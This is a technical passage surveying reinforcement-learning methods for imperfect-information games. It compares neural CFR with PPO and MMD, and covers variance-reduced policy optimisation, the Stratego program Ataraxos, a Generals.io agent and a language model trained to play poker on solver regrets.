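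One experiment could decide between the hybrid and plain policy gradient methods. Researchers would run VR-DeepDCFR+, the simpler of Xu and colleagues' two methods, on the five larger games under Rudolph and colleagues' procedure. They would also run tuned PPO and MMD on Xu and colleagues' small games. Every method would get the same number of hyperparameter settings and fresh random seeds, and training would continue until the exploitability curves flattened. Adding one method to the five larger games would take 1,000 runs, or about 49,000 processor hours at the original study's average of about 49 hours per run.

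If VR-DeepDCFR+ won in every game, the earlier result would reflect ESCHER's weaknesses rather than those of neural CFR in general. If PPO won in every game, that would mean Xu and colleagues' policy gradient baselines were weak. If CFR won in small games and PPO in large ones, that would suggest that the best choice depends on how much of the game the algorithm can cover in training. The test should include a poker game of intermediate size, since none of the five larger games has bets or stacks.

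### Less noise in PPO's advantages

PPO usually estimates advantages from the rest of the sampled play, which makes the estimates noisy in games where good players randomise. Suppose player one in Kuhn poker bluffs with the Jack against a Queen, and player two calls one time in three. The bluff loses two chips when player two calls and wins one otherwise, so it averages zero. An estimate based on the final payoff is either −2 or +1, with a variance of 2, even if the program has the correct value for every position.

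In chess this noise tends to fade, because the players settle on particular moves. In poker it persists at equilibrium. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (the title refers to generalised advantage estimation, PPO's standard method) removes it with a network that estimates the value of each action and sees both players' hidden information during training. With $V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(s,a)$, no discounting and the full length of the play, the new estimate is

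$$\hat A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)+\sum_{k\ge t}\big[r_k+V(s_{k+1})-Q(s_k,a_k)\big].$$

The bracketed terms correct the network's errors on average. If the network is exact, they are all zero and the bluff gets its correct value whether player two calls or folds. DREAM uses essentially the same baseline correction, but PPO needs no importance weights because it samples from its current strategy.

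The resulting method, variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO), lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of PPO, MMD and PPG in medium-sized games. It also beat PerfectDou, previously the strongest program for the Chinese card game dou dizhu, given the same training budget. In two-player no-limit hold'em, it had a positive win rate against Slumbot without search or a preset list of raise sizes. Beating Slumbot is weak evidence of low exploitability, but ReBeL and DeepStack used bet sizes chosen by human experts.

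VRPO's comparison did not include neural CFR methods. VRPO's success suggests that some of what research on hybrids has shown about reducing variance is useful without regret matching.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are over 10^33 possible arrangements, far too many to list in a public belief state. DeepNash won nearly all its games against older Stratego programs, but in demonstration games against human players at the 2023 world championship it won 19 and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

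*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego at a superhuman level. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The result appeared in *Nature* in autumn 2026, according to Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026).

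Ataraxos learns through self-play with a regularised policy gradient. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then gradually reduces both in proportion. When Sokota and colleagues reduced regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

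Ataraxos also searches during play. A third network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples many of these predictions, plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 moves, and averages the value network's estimates of the positions it reaches. It then makes one MMD update to its strategy for the current decision and picks a move from the updated strategy. Because it samples the hidden pieces, the computation needed does not grow with the number of possible arrangements.

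Search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, which corresponds to scoring about 67% against the version without search. It needed the third term of the MMD update, which penalises moving away from the trained strategy. Without this penalty, search lowered the rating to 1733 because it exploited quirks of its simulated opponent that other opponents did not share.

Training Ataraxos used 16 graphics processors for a week and another four for four days, and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many self-play games as DeepNash, so faster hardware and software do not explain the whole saving.

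The match is better evidence than most because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned $100 for each win. But nobody has measured Ataraxos's exploitability, and no neural CFR method played in the same conditions. The result establishes that a policy gradient method can succeed in a game too large for ordinary belief-state search, but it leaves open whether CFR's regrets would have been useful there.

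Policy gradients have also worked in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with a hidden map. Straka and Schmid report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that a generic training loop took their program to first place among over 5,000 players. The project's page, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, gives the program's record against the top two humans as 199 wins and 70 losses, after 260 billion training steps.

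### Language models trained on a solver's regrets

A CFR solver can also supply the rewards for a policy gradient method. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to play poker. They first trained it to imitate about 5,000 examples of solver moves with written explanations, then trained it with PPO. The reward for each action was its accumulated regret in a finished CFR solution, minus the mean over all actions and divided by the standard deviation.

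In Leduc poker, the original model lost 68.5 chips to CFR+ over 100 hands. Imitation followed by regret-based rewards reduced the loss to 34 chips, whereas imitation followed by rewards for winning increased it to 103.5. Giving the model access to a solver during play reduced it to 3. These totals are noisy, because if a typical hand wins or loses three chips, luck alone moves a 100-hand total by about 30. Dai and colleagues reduced this noise by replaying each deal with the seats swapped.

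The reward also favours a single action in games that require mixing. Suppose three actions have accumulated regrets of 4, 2 and 0. Regret matching plays the first two in a ratio of two to one. The rewards are about 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the strategy with the highest expected reward always plays the first action. In CFR the regrets would change in response and restore the mixture, but here the solver has already finished, so the regrets are fixed. PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model only reduces this effect.

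### Which method to try first

If a table of the whole game fits in memory, tabular CFR is the best choice. It solves even the five larger benchmark games to high precision, and no neural method in these comparisons has an advantage that justifies losing that accuracy.

For a larger game in which the program can learn only from single plays, PPO or MMD is the sensible starting point, with an entropy bonus that is stronger than usual and decreases during training. Both are simple, widely available and supported by the largest comparison so far. If the training software reveals the hidden information, VRPO's action values are worth adding. In a poker-like game, VR-DeepDCFR+ is also worth trying with the same tuning budget, because the evidence for PPO comes mostly from board games.

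Deep CFR and Single Deep CFR use external sampling, which is possible if the simulator can return to earlier positions. Rudolph and colleagues compared only methods that learn from single plays, so they left these two out. External sampling suits short games with few actions, such as limit poker, but policy gradients are more practical in long games with many actions.

Users who need a guarantee have some reason to prefer CFR, but less than its theory might suggest. Tabular CFR has a useful guarantee, as do methods that keep exact regrets and use a network only to speed up convergence. The bounds for Deep CFR and ESCHER are too loose to certify a trained strategy. *GAE Falls Short* cites proofs that regularised policy gradients can reach an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. Those proofs do not certify a particular trained network either, so a user who needs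 assurance has to measure exploitability or train an opponent to look for weaknesses.

When a program has seconds to search during play, the size of the belief state determines which search methods are feasible. In hold'em, each player has about a thousand possible private hands, so ReBeL and similar methods can evaluate every hand and compute a new strategy for each situation. In games with far more possibilities, the program has to sample them, as Ataraxos does, or avoid full belief states, as does Obscuro, the superhuman Fog of War chess program from *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. Ataraxos's search makes only one update, which limits its benefit however long it runs, and Sokota and colleagues suggest borrowing ideas from Obscuro to overcome this limit.

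A program that has to answer in milliseconds needs a trained strategy network. Ataraxos's network alone takes about 4 milliseconds per move on one graphics processor, compared with 1.26 seconds for the full search. A 0.26-second search provides about 60% of the full search's gain in rating.
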